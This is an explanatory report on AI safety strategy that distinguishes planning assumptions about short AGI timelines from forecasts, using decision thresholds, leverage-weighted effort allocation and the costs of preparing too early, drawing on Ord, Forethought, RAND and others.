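# Planning for short AI timelines versus believing in them

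## What is the difference between planning for an early date and expecting it?

A household that insures its home against fire does not expect a fire. It thinks a fire is very unlikely, but it pays a premium every year because it can afford the premium and could not afford an uninsured fire.

Many artificial intelligence (AI) safety organisations, meaning the research groups, charities and company teams that work to prevent serious harm from AI, prepare for very capable systems to arrive within a few years. They commonly explain that starting too late would be worse than starting too early. Someone who thinks an early arrival is unlikely can accept that reason, so readers cannot tell from the plan alone what the planner expects. They often treat it as a forecast anyway.

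### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but they define it differently, so a date means little without its definition. Nobody has the evidence to pick out a single year, so a proper timeline spreads probability over many years. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. For example, a forecaster might have a credence of 10% in AGI by 2029 and 50% in AGI by 2038. A planning assumption is something a planner treats as true in order to plan, whether or not she thinks it likely.

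In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the largest risks to humanity, forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his probability, runs from 2029 to the 2120s. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years.

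The definition is a little loose. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that the milestones Ord groups together, such as the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress, could come years apart and would each need a separate distribution. The objection is fair, but it widens the uncertainty and so supports Ord's case against naming one year.

The mode of a timeline, its single most likely year, can fall well before the median. Ord's curve peaks early because it rises fast and then trails off over a century. He gives no peak year, but a rough estimate comes from fitting a log-normal curve, a standard lopsided shape, to his median (12 years out) and his 1 in 5 point (5 years out). The fitted curve has a spread of σ ≈ 1.04 and peaks at 12 × e^(−σ²), which is about 4 years out, or 2030. The chance of arrival by then is only about 15%. Ord could therefore name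 2030 as the most likely year while giving even odds of arrival by 2038. If he ran a programme that had to be ready by the time the chance of arrival reached 1 in 10, he would prepare for 2029.

Ord draws the same contrast using figures from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo's curve at that time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had its 10% point in 2027, its peak in 2028 and its median in 2030, with the last 10% of the probability beyond 2050. He put the chance of arrival by the end of his peak year at 27%, so a report that he "expected AGI in 2028" would have misrepresented him, since he thought it would probably not have arrived by then. Ord imagines a policy maker who hears the curve explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this conclusion understates how informative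 the curve is but is still a better summary than "4 years", because most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Credences like these should change with the evidence, and Kokotajlo's have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in November that they now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. Ord's figures predate METR's estimate.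 In July he repeated the 2038 median to the interviewer Rob Wiblin and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

"Short timelines" now means dates for AGI within a few years of the time of writing. Ord, following the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short, while people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30. A forecast of 10 or 20 years now counts as long, so the phrase needs a number of years beside it whenever it is used.

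### Four statements that name the same year

An organisation could publish all four of these invented sentences in the same week without contradicting itself.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 15%." | The evidence supports a different probability. |
| Planning assumption | "We are choosing this year's projects as if AGI will arrive in 2029." | The preparation costs more than it is worth. |
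| Target | "We intend to build AGI by the end of 2029." | The builders miss the date, or should never have set it. |
| Illustrative scenario | "It is June 2029, and the company's newest model now runs its own research." | Events could not plausibly unfold that way. |

Of the four, only the forecast includes a probability. If 2029 passes without AGI, the forecaster who gave it a 15% chance has little to explain, and the planner may still have chosen well, as the family did in insuring a house that never burned. The company with the target has missed it. Real documents often don't fit the table so neatly. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they then thought most likely, though their median estimates were later.

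Business forecasters have long known about this confusion. In *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of their OTexts forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write that people frequently confuse forecasts with plans and goals, which they call "three different things". In OTexts' *Key principles*, they describe a manager who raises a sales forecast before ordering stock, because unsold goods cost much less than lost sales. They object only to calling the raised number a forecast, not to the larger order, since the adjustment belongs to planning.

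The stock manager faces an asymmetric loss: erring in one direction is worse than erring equally far in the other. She hedges by ordering extra, which means she prepares for an outcome more than its probability alone would justify because the stakes are high. A safety group with a median of 2038 that prepares for 2029 is doing much the same. It may also be motivated by leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Ord thinks that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. The next section calculates how probable an early date must be to justify such a plan. Hedging can also go too far. Ord suspects, without being sure, that people already working on AI risk have begun to bet on early arrival when they mean only to hedge against it.

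### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers call the attitude behind a planning assumption "acceptance". Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that people guide their actions partly by what they believe and partly by what they accept in a given context. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, quotes one of Bratman's cases. A man planning a construction project must decide now whether to do it all at once or in two parts. The contractors can give him only a range of likely costs. He takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and on that basis works out whether he can afford the whole job. Bratman adds that if someone offered the man a bet on the actual total, with the closest guess winning, he would reason differently.

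A bet is also a useful test of whether someone expects the AI timeline they plan for. If a director plans for 2029 and would also bet on 2029 at even odds, she expects it. If she would bet on a date in the late 2030s instead, she has accepted 2029 for planning but doesn't expect it.

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, also published in 1992. According to the definitions Alston quotes in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, to believe that p is to have a disposition "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p" when one attends to the matter. To accept p is to make it one's policy to take p as given and to reason and act from it in some setting, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Alston thinks Cohen's account of belief is too narrow, because believers also tend to act and reason on what they believe, but he keeps the distinction.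 *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, by Soter, reports broad agreement among the main writers on the distinction's central features.

One of those features is choice. Mosterín (2002) observes in *Acceptance Without Belief* that he can raise his arm for a thousand dollars, but can't decide what to believe any more than he can decide what to see. A director can decide to plan for 2029, but she can't decide in the same way to find 2029 likely. She would need evidence, or would have to look for it selectively and hope that this convinced her.

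Acceptance also varies with context. Mosterín describes a planned toll bridge whose future traffic is unknown. The engineer accepts an unrealistically high figure so that the bridge will stand, and the financial manager accepts an unrealistically low one so that the tolls will cover the cost. One person could do both jobs and accept both figures without confusion, because each guards against a different mistake. Similarly, a charitable foundation might assume a date of 2029 when it funds emergency plans and 2045 when it decides whether to train doctoral students. The family with the fire insurance does the same kind of thing when it takes out a 25-year mortgage on the house.

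The builder's fear of running out of money is a good practical reason to budget for the highest price, but it is not evidence that the plumber will charge it. Likewise, a safety organisation that argues it should plan for 2029 because being unprepared would be disastrous has offered no evidence about when AGI will come. Critics who respond by attacking the forecast misunderstand the argument, and so do supporters who cite the argument as a reason to think AGI is near.

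According to Lynch, another difference is that belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. (Mosterín thinks both can be treated either way.) This difference explains much of why plans are hard to interpret. Planners with credences of 15% and 90% in AGI by 2029 may both write "we assume 2029", which sounds more certain than either planner's forecast would. A reader therefore can't infer a planner's probability from that sentence.

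A plan does reveal a little about what the planner believes. Alston describes a defensive captain in American football who lines up his players for a run up the middle because that seems the most likely play, though he isn't sure of it. The captain could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the opposite way. A serious planning assumption therefore suggests that the planner gives the date more than a negligible chance. Alston also treats a mere working hypothesis as weaker than acceptance, and planning assumptions can be either. An organisation may base its budget on 2029 or only try the date out in an afternoon workshop.

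The philosopher Alfred Mele, drawing on work in psychology, holds that the consequences of a mistake can affect what people believe as well as how they act. On his account, people need less evidence to believe something when believing it falsely would do them little harm, and more when it would do them great harm. Lynch discusses Mele's example of Gordon, a CIA officer suspected of being a double agent. Gordon's colleagues would run serious risks if they wrongly believed him innocent, so on Mele's account they lean towards believing him guilty. Lynch replies that they may think he is probably innocent but treat him as guilty to be safe. If Mele is right, researchers who dread preparing for AI too late could come to believe in early dates because of that dread, and asking them for a probability instead of a plan would not remove the bias. If Lynch is right, their caution may affect only their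 plans, and the probabilities they give may be unbiased.

The rest of this report examines how often people mistake a planning assumption about AI for a forecast, and whether that mistake explains why safety researchers, their funders and the employees of AI companies seem biased towards early dates. Another possible explanation is that some of them are engaged in motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief because they want it or find it useful rather than because the evidence supports it. Critics sometimes call this bias "motivated optimism". Here the phrase means leaning towards early arrival, whether or not the person welcomes it, so a researcher who dreads AGI can be an optimist in this sense.

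## When does it pay to plan for a date you think unlikely?

A governor has to decide whether to order an evacuation before she can be sure a hurricane will hit. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the rule that weather forecasters recommend for such choices. If evacuating costs C, and staying put through a hurricane would cost L in damage and suffering, she should evacuate when the probability of a hit exceeds C/L. If C is a tenth of L, she should evacuate at any probability above 10%. If she does so whenever the forecast is 15%, the evacuation will turn out to be unnecessary 17 times out of 20, but she will still have followed the right policy.

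A safety organisation deciding whether to prepare for AGI by the end of 2029 can use the same reasoning with one change. Palmer and Richardson assume that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Nobody can promise that AI safety work will do that, so the rule needs a third quantity, a, for the fraction of the loss that preparation prevents.

### The threshold

Let p be the planner's credence in AGI by the end of 2029. If she does nothing, she expects to lose pL. If she prepares, she pays C whether or not AGI arrives, and because preparation averts only part of the loss, she still expects to lose p(1 − a)L. Preparing is the cheaper choice when

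C + p(1 − a)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − a)L from both sides leaves C < paL, and dividing by aL gives the rule:

p > C/(aL)

Suppose preparing costs 1 unit, AGI would do 20 units of harm if it arrived while nobody was ready, and preparation would avert half of that harm. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of AGI arriving by that date is above 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10%.

| Credence in AGI by the end of 2029 | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of preparing |
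|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 7.0 |

If preparing for AGI by 2029 is worthwhile only when its probability is above 10%, a planner who puts the probability at 12% and one who puts it at 60% should both prepare. Anyone who sees only their plans can infer that each puts the probability above 10%, but not whether either expects AGI by 2029. A planner who puts it at 9% should not prepare, even though that forecast is close to the first planner's.

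Even that inference requires the observer to know what the planners think is at stake. Suppose he believes that AGI arriving before people are prepared would do only 4 units of harm. He will calculate a threshold of 1/(0.5 × 4), or 50%, and conclude that anyone preparing for 2029 thinks AGI more likely than not by then. He will be right about one planner and badly wrong about the other. This mistake is probably common, because people who worry less about AI than safety researchers do will tend to overestimate how likely the researchers think early AGI is.

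A large loss doesn't justify preparing if the preparation wouldn't work. If it averted only a twentieth of the 20 units, the threshold would be 100%. The fraction averted, a, tends to be smaller for nearer dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that under the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. A planner might reasonably prepare for 2030 but not for next year, even if she gave both the same probability.

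The threshold falls when preparation is useful even if AGI comes late. For example, the planner might train staff who can do other work, so that half of what she spends keeps its value if AGI comes late. Her net cost is then 1 if AGI comes by 2029 and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the threshold drops to about 5%.

### Dividing effort between dates

Most organisations have to divide people and money among several possible dates, and the best division depends on leverage as well as probability. Suppose that each doubling of the work aimed at a timeline does the same amount of good if that timeline turns out to be the real one. That amount is the timeline's leverage. Each extra hour then does less good the more hours a timeline already has. The planner gets the most from her staff by giving each timeline hours in proportion to its probability times its leverage, because an extra hour then does the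 same expected good on every timeline.

In this invented example, "short" means AGI by the end of 2029, "medium" means the 2030s, and "long" means 2040 or later.

| Timeline | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Long | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 12% |

An observer who assumes that this planner divides her effort by probability alone will think she gives AGI by 2029 a 48% chance, when she gives it 20%. He will also think it is her most likely outcome, when she thinks the 2030s more than twice as likely. He could recover her beliefs by dividing each share of effort by its leverage and rescaling the results to 100%, but organisations rarely publish their leverage estimates. The gap would be wider if extra hours never lost value, because she should then put all her effort into the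 timeline with the highest product of probability and leverage, which is the one she gives a 20% chance.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay in a newsletter from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, does the same calculation with real estimates. It starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Compared with work that pays off in 2029–2036, the essay gives work that pays off earlier three times the leverage and work that pays off later a third of the leverage. These weights change the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

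The author derived the multipliers crudely from answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey, and warns that they are "quite possibly" all wrong. They still make a large difference. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028. A funder who shared his views and followed the essay's method would put 44% of its effort into the years before 2029, and an outsider could easily mistake that share for the funder's forecast.

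The essay applies the numbers to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. She should enrol if she uses Greenblatt's weights alone. If she includes leverage, she should go straight to work, because the degree would take up the years that count most. Working immediately gives her 87 points of the adjusted total, compared with about 60 if she studies first. Two students with identical forecasts could therefore choose differently because one doubts the leverage multipliers.

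### Does work on short timelines have more leverage?

The multiplier of 3 needs a defence. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, offered an early one from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared a little extra safety work aimed at AGI "soon", within 20 years, with a little aimed at AGI "later", 20 to 70 years off. Nobody knew even roughly how hard the problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work people do on it. An extra unit of work then matters less in proportion to that total. The value of soon work relative to later work is the product of three ratios:

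- how probable "soon" is relative to "later" (median estimate 0.22);
- how well people today can direct their work at each problem (1.5 in favour of soon);
- how much total work the later problem will eventually receive relative to the soon one (10).

The medians came from a handful of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, and their product is about 3.3. On this model, people who thought the later period between four and five times as likely should therefore have preferred to spend the next hour on the earlier one.

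The model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that attention to a field attracts more attention, so anyone who enlarges a field by 1% today leaves it 1% larger permanently. The comparison then depends on the ratio between the amounts of work each problem has received so far. The median of his colleagues' estimates of that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. The individual estimates varied so much that replacing one colleague's numbers with another's could reverse the answer.

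The first model's result depends mostly on the factor of 10, which represents neglect. If AGI comes soon, only the people already paying attention will have had time to prepare. According to *Timelines to what?*, Greenblatt similarly argues that on longer timelines many more people, including world leaders, will take up the problem. But the advantage of short-timeline work shrinks as more people do it. If enough newcomers joined to cut its leverage in the invented example from 3 to 1.5, the shares would become 32%, 53% and 16%, and the medium timeline would deserve the most effort. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk already hedge too much, which is a reason to think some of this has happened.

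Longer timelines also give people already concerned about AI risk more time to raise money and recruit colleagues. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that the effective altruism community, a major source of people and money for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between 2.6 and 9 times their current size in ten years. Someone who spends this year recruiting could add several people's work by the late 2030s, but very little by 2028.

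A different argument for giving early dates extra weight is that the near future is easier to see. If AGI arrives within a few years, researchers already have a good idea which companies will build it, with what techniques, and under which political leaders. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares people's view of time to nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to address it. Work on a distant threat is therefore usually worth more when done later. This is a good reason to put off detailed technical work on systems that nobody can yet describe. It is a weaker reason to put off training researchers or building institutions, which will be useful across many kinds of AI.

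Foresight also helps only if there is time to act on it. Forethought doubts that the safety community could spend most of its money effectively if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, because new projects and new researchers take too long to get going.

Some people give short timelines more weight because they think the danger is greater there. Fast progress leaves governments and companies less time to react and less chance to use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones. But a planner should also consider how much of the danger she can remove, which may be little if disaster on a short timeline is close to certain, and how valuable the future she saves would be. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because an early date makes it more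 likely that a few people would seize extreme power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar. Funders probably don't, because they can spend large sums more productively with more time. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate, Forethought finds the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more. These estimates are shaky, but they show that the multiplier depends on the person and the kind of work as much as on the date, so a researcher and a funder with the same forecast could rationally plan for dates a decade apart.

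People who favour short-timeline planning also argue that its mistakes are easier to correct. A group that prepares for 2029 and sees no AGI can turn to the 2030s, whereas a group that prepared for 2045 can't recover the years it missed if AGI arrives in 2029. Forethought agrees that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can later take up other problems. The argument works for research that a team can speed up by adding people, but not for projects that need many years in sequence, such as negotiating a treaty or helping a candidate for state office climb to national office, because a group that starts these only in 2030 has lost the intervening years.

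The last argument is that work for the earlier date has to come first. Suppose a team of fixed size thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. Work done in the second decade can help only with the later date, so if the team wants to put equal labour into preparing for each date, it must spend the whole first decade on the earlier one. In year three, every member would be preparing for a date to which the team gives a 50% chance, even if the team had no special view about leverage.

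The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that work in the second decade can replace work in the first, which isn't true of slow projects. Applying the argument repeatedly can also postpone long-term work indefinitely. If AGI still seems equally likely in 10 or 20 years when 2036 comes, the same reasoning will lead a team to spend another decade on the nearer date. Adding the ordering argument to a full allowance for neglect would count the later decade twice and inflate the case for short timelines, because Cotton-Barratt's factor of 10 already includes the work that people will do in later years.

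### Preparing without agreeing on the odds

The threshold rule requires a probability, but many people who argue for early preparation try to make their case without one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a period in which AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. The paper argues that much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes and would be enormously worthwhile if it does. It warns against waiting for certainty, since a homeowner can't buy insurance once she sees smoke under the kitchen door.

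The formula compares preparing now with never preparing, but a planner can often wait a year and learn more. If getting ready takes five years, though, she has to start five years before AGI arrives, when the evidence may still be weak. Some preparation is cheap. For example, a company can commit in advance to adopting particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Until then it pays for little more than the tests, so C, the cost of preparing, is close to zero and almost any credence in an early date will justify the commitment.

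The comparison with home insurance makes a safety programme look better than it is in one respect. An insurer will almost certainly pay after a fire, so *a* is close to 1, whereas a safety programme might fail when people need it. The authors also don't need to rely much on the insurance argument, because they think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and say it may well begin within ten years.

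In an April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues set out at more length the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AI that transforms the economy and society arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators might improvise badly, and better organised countries might pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 after preparation began in the 2020s, the apparent downside is that governments invested early in technical staff and in ways to test and monitor AI systems, which they could use anyway. Sarma and colleagues call this a common argument and also give objections to it, which the next section covers.

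They accept the argument only for safety and security policy. There, they write, governments should assume "the shorter of plausible timelines", because a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too soon. They think support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline. On jobs and education, they would let governments respond to effects they can observe, provided that the means to respond, such as better unemployment insurance, already exist. This fits the threshold rule well. A government with a single forecast could plan for 2029 when it tests whether AI systems can help build weapons, and for no particular date when it retrains workers.

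Sarma and colleagues compare planning for short AI timelines to defence planning. Military planners may disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan or another attack like the one on September 11, 2001, but they "do not wait for consensus on those probabilities" before working out how to respond. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle without preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend that government agencies add short AI timelines to the contingencies they plan for.

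The comparison with defence planning works for contingency plans. A war plan costs very little next to a war, so a defence ministry can afford to write one for an event it thinks very unlikely. Probability still matters, because planners have to judge which scenarios are plausible, and that sets a rough minimum. The comparison is little help with more expensive commitments. Moving half of a safety organisation's staff onto short-timeline work is closer to stationing an army on the border, and the organisation needs a higher probability or a better estimate of leverage to justify it.

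Few people who hear that a ministry has a plan for an invasion conclude that its generals expect one, but Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that AI safety work might be misread in this way. If work aimed at early AGI grew too large and suggested confidence that AGI was coming soon, he wrote, it could look silly when AGI did not arrive on schedule, and people might then pay less attention to the more likely case of AGI arriving later. He thought the field should be able to guard against this.

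## What does it cost to prepare too early?

The usual case for preparing early assumes that a planner who turns out to be wrong loses only what she spent. Take a planner who can spend 1 unit on preparations that would avert 10 units of harm if AGI arrived by the end of 2029. On that assumption she should go ahead if she puts the chance of arrival above 10%. But suppose she loses a further R units if the date passes without AGI, perhaps because people stop listening to her or because a policy she fought for no longer makes sense. With p for her credence, C for what she spends and aL for the harm she averts, preparing pays when

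C + (1 − p)R < paL

which rearranges to

p > (C + R)/(aL + R)

If R is 1, the threshold for preparing rises from 10% to 18%, and if R is 2, it rises to 25%. A planner who gives AGI by 2029 a 15% chance should therefore prepare if being early costs only money, but hold back if R is 1 or more.

### Work that takes five years or more

Many good projects produce results only after several years, and a planner who assumes AGI by 2029 won't start them. The examples in Ord's Forethought essay include founding a research field, finishing a PhD, building a movement, rising through a government department and writing a book. In his example, a book takes about five years to plan, place with a publisher, write, publish and begin to influence people. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had if AI were no concern.

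Toby Ord used to give more weight to the danger of being too late. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close, and after it came out he decided there was no time for another. He now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. His examples are successes, though, and he chose them knowing that AGI had not arrived in time to undermine them.

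The 80% figure depends on the project's length and the forecast. A log-normal curve fitted to Ord's figures puts the chance of arrival within ten years at about 43%, so a ten-year project would keep about 57% of its value. A reader commenting on the essay gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years. On those odds, a book that took five years and had to come out before that happened would keep half its value.

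Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. The risk that the results come too late would seldom change her choice by itself, because a person's best option is often several times better than her second best. Ord also favours immediate work because AI safety is neglected today, and this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late.

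Research that is unfinished when capable AI arrives may still be worth something. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand a half-finished research agenda to the first capable AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. One reader replied that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of about ten. If so, a five-year project would keep 82% of its expected value under Ord's forecast, compared with 80% if unfinished work were worthless. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive first, it would keep 19% instead of 10%.

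Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early AI. He is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and worries that they have gone past hedging into betting. Hedging and betting differ in degree. A planner who thinks AGI by 2029 is 20% likely can be hedging if she devotes half her effort to that scenario, provided the work has enough leverage, but if she devotes nine-tenths she is probably betting.

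Ord admits that the field's whole portfolio is hard to see, and appeals are a poor guide to it. Another reader objected that many researchers studying problems other than alignment never ask how to solve them if AI comes soon, so the field may be poorly hedged against AI arriving early. Ord and this reader could both be right, since people may talk mostly about AI arriving in 2028 while doing work that would suit its arrival in 2040.

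In a July interview with Wiblin, Ord said he would like people to specialise, with some working on early dates and others on late ones. A researcher can then reasonably prepare only for 2028 if enough colleagues prepare for the 2030s. It would be a mistake to treat one date as certain while everyone else makes the same bet.

### What a later future is worth

Focusing on an early AI arrival gives up more value if the futures people could save with a later arrival are better than those they could save with an early one. Forethought's January 2026 note compares three scenarios without considering how likely each is.

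- **AI research fully automated by the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Governments have made no binding agreements, and progress afterwards is fast enough that one company or country could gain an unbeatable lead.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and the leading companies may be new ones. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI.
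- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to learn and to raise money, and progress after automation is probably slower.

The note separates two ways of helping. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for example by preventing coups carried out with AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over. Work against takeover is therefore worth more on dates that lead to better futures, and work on improving the future is worth more on dates when takeover is less likely.

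To compare the futures, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated four probabilities for each date, assuming that AI does not take over. Multiplying the four gives a rough chance of reaching a nearly ideal future.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
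| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of compromise between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor is three to five times as hopeful as MacAskill, but both think the 2035 future better than the 2027 one, she by 29% and he by 54%. These are the figures behind the note's estimate of 30–50%. Both also rate 2035 well above 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so her margin there should be about 75% and not the 93% in the note.)

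Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection, where the numbers are least certain. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure of the last row. If the two dates differed only in the first two rows, 2035 would be just 4% better on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Both warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. The estimate is too weak to settle which date to work on, but it undermines the assumption that preventing a takeover is worth the same whenever it happens.

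The note advises people who can start at once to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on 2035. This advice depends less on these numbers than on how quickly each group can act. The end of 2027 is now only about a year away, so very few people can still follow the first part. Funders have another reason to focus on 2035, because slower progress could let them pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control by then. A funder that concentrated on 2027 would spend its money badly, and on futures that may also be less valuable.

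### Policies that outlast the forecast

Governments and companies can also regret what they do in a hurry. In *Import AI 405* (2025), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. He had previously backed only measures he thought useful on any timeline, such as independent testing of AI systems, closer monitoring of the economy and better security at AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived that soon.

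The stronger measures he considered would be serious mistakes if the early dates were wrong. Extreme security would make AI companies miserable places to work and slow them down, and they might tire of it and abandon it. Requiring outside testing before release would make releases harder and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024.

Some readers objected to Clark counting slower progress as a loss, since he works for a company whose founders had wanted to avoid fuelling a race. For anyone who thinks AI companies are moving dangerously fast, slower progress is a benefit on every timeline, so R is smaller and the threshold lower. The worry about backlash still applies, though, because a company that adopts extreme security in 2026 and drops it in 2029 will be less ready for AGI in 2035 than one that adopts milder rules and keeps them.

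Other policies have effects that nobody can undo. Ord suggests that by 2035, US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He writes that the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The controls could therefore help the United States if AGI arrives in 2028 and hurt it if AGI arrives in 2035. This is a conjecture, but if Ord is right, repealing the controls in 2035 would not reverse the growth of China's chip industry.

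Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report also makes the case for preparing early, point to costs that are hard to measure. Compliance rules favour large companies over start-ups. Limits on openly released models can concentrate power in a few firms, and badly designed rules can stop people using today's AI for defence. Nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged, but a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on whoever failed to prepare, so officials may give the less visible costs too little weight. Money and staff devoted to preparing for a speculative early date also cannot be used to address the harms that AI causes now.

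They add that people can use the asymmetry between early and late preparation to defend almost any amount of spending, because a large enough catastrophe makes every precaution look cheap. The threshold rule prevents this only if the planner applies it to each extra step. A company's first safety team may avert a good deal of harm, while a tenth team that costs as much may avert very little, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

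### Losing credibility

Clark's third example of a measure he might regret was trying to get policymakers' attention by publicising specific ways to misuse AI. If the misuse never came, he would look alarmist, and policymakers would be harder to persuade the next time. The publicity might also give someone the idea. Ord thinks the whole field of catastrophic AI risk may lose much of its influence in a similar way if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, because the public will see its ideas as discredited.

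In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI have already done harm. He thinks they gave AI companies free publicity, encouraged the White House to see language models as vital to national survival, and distracted people from present problems such as cybercrime and misinformation. He also expects people to ignore such warnings when AGI really is close. Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the companies' own marketing and products, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed. He still supports preparing, wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years "is not a lot".

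He is complaining about forecasts, but the harm he describes also affects planners who never made one. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 15% chance of AGI by 2029 and tells everyone it is planning for 2029. By its own estimate, there is an 85% chance that the date will pass without AGI. If that happens, anyone who took the plan for a prediction will think the organisation was wrong.

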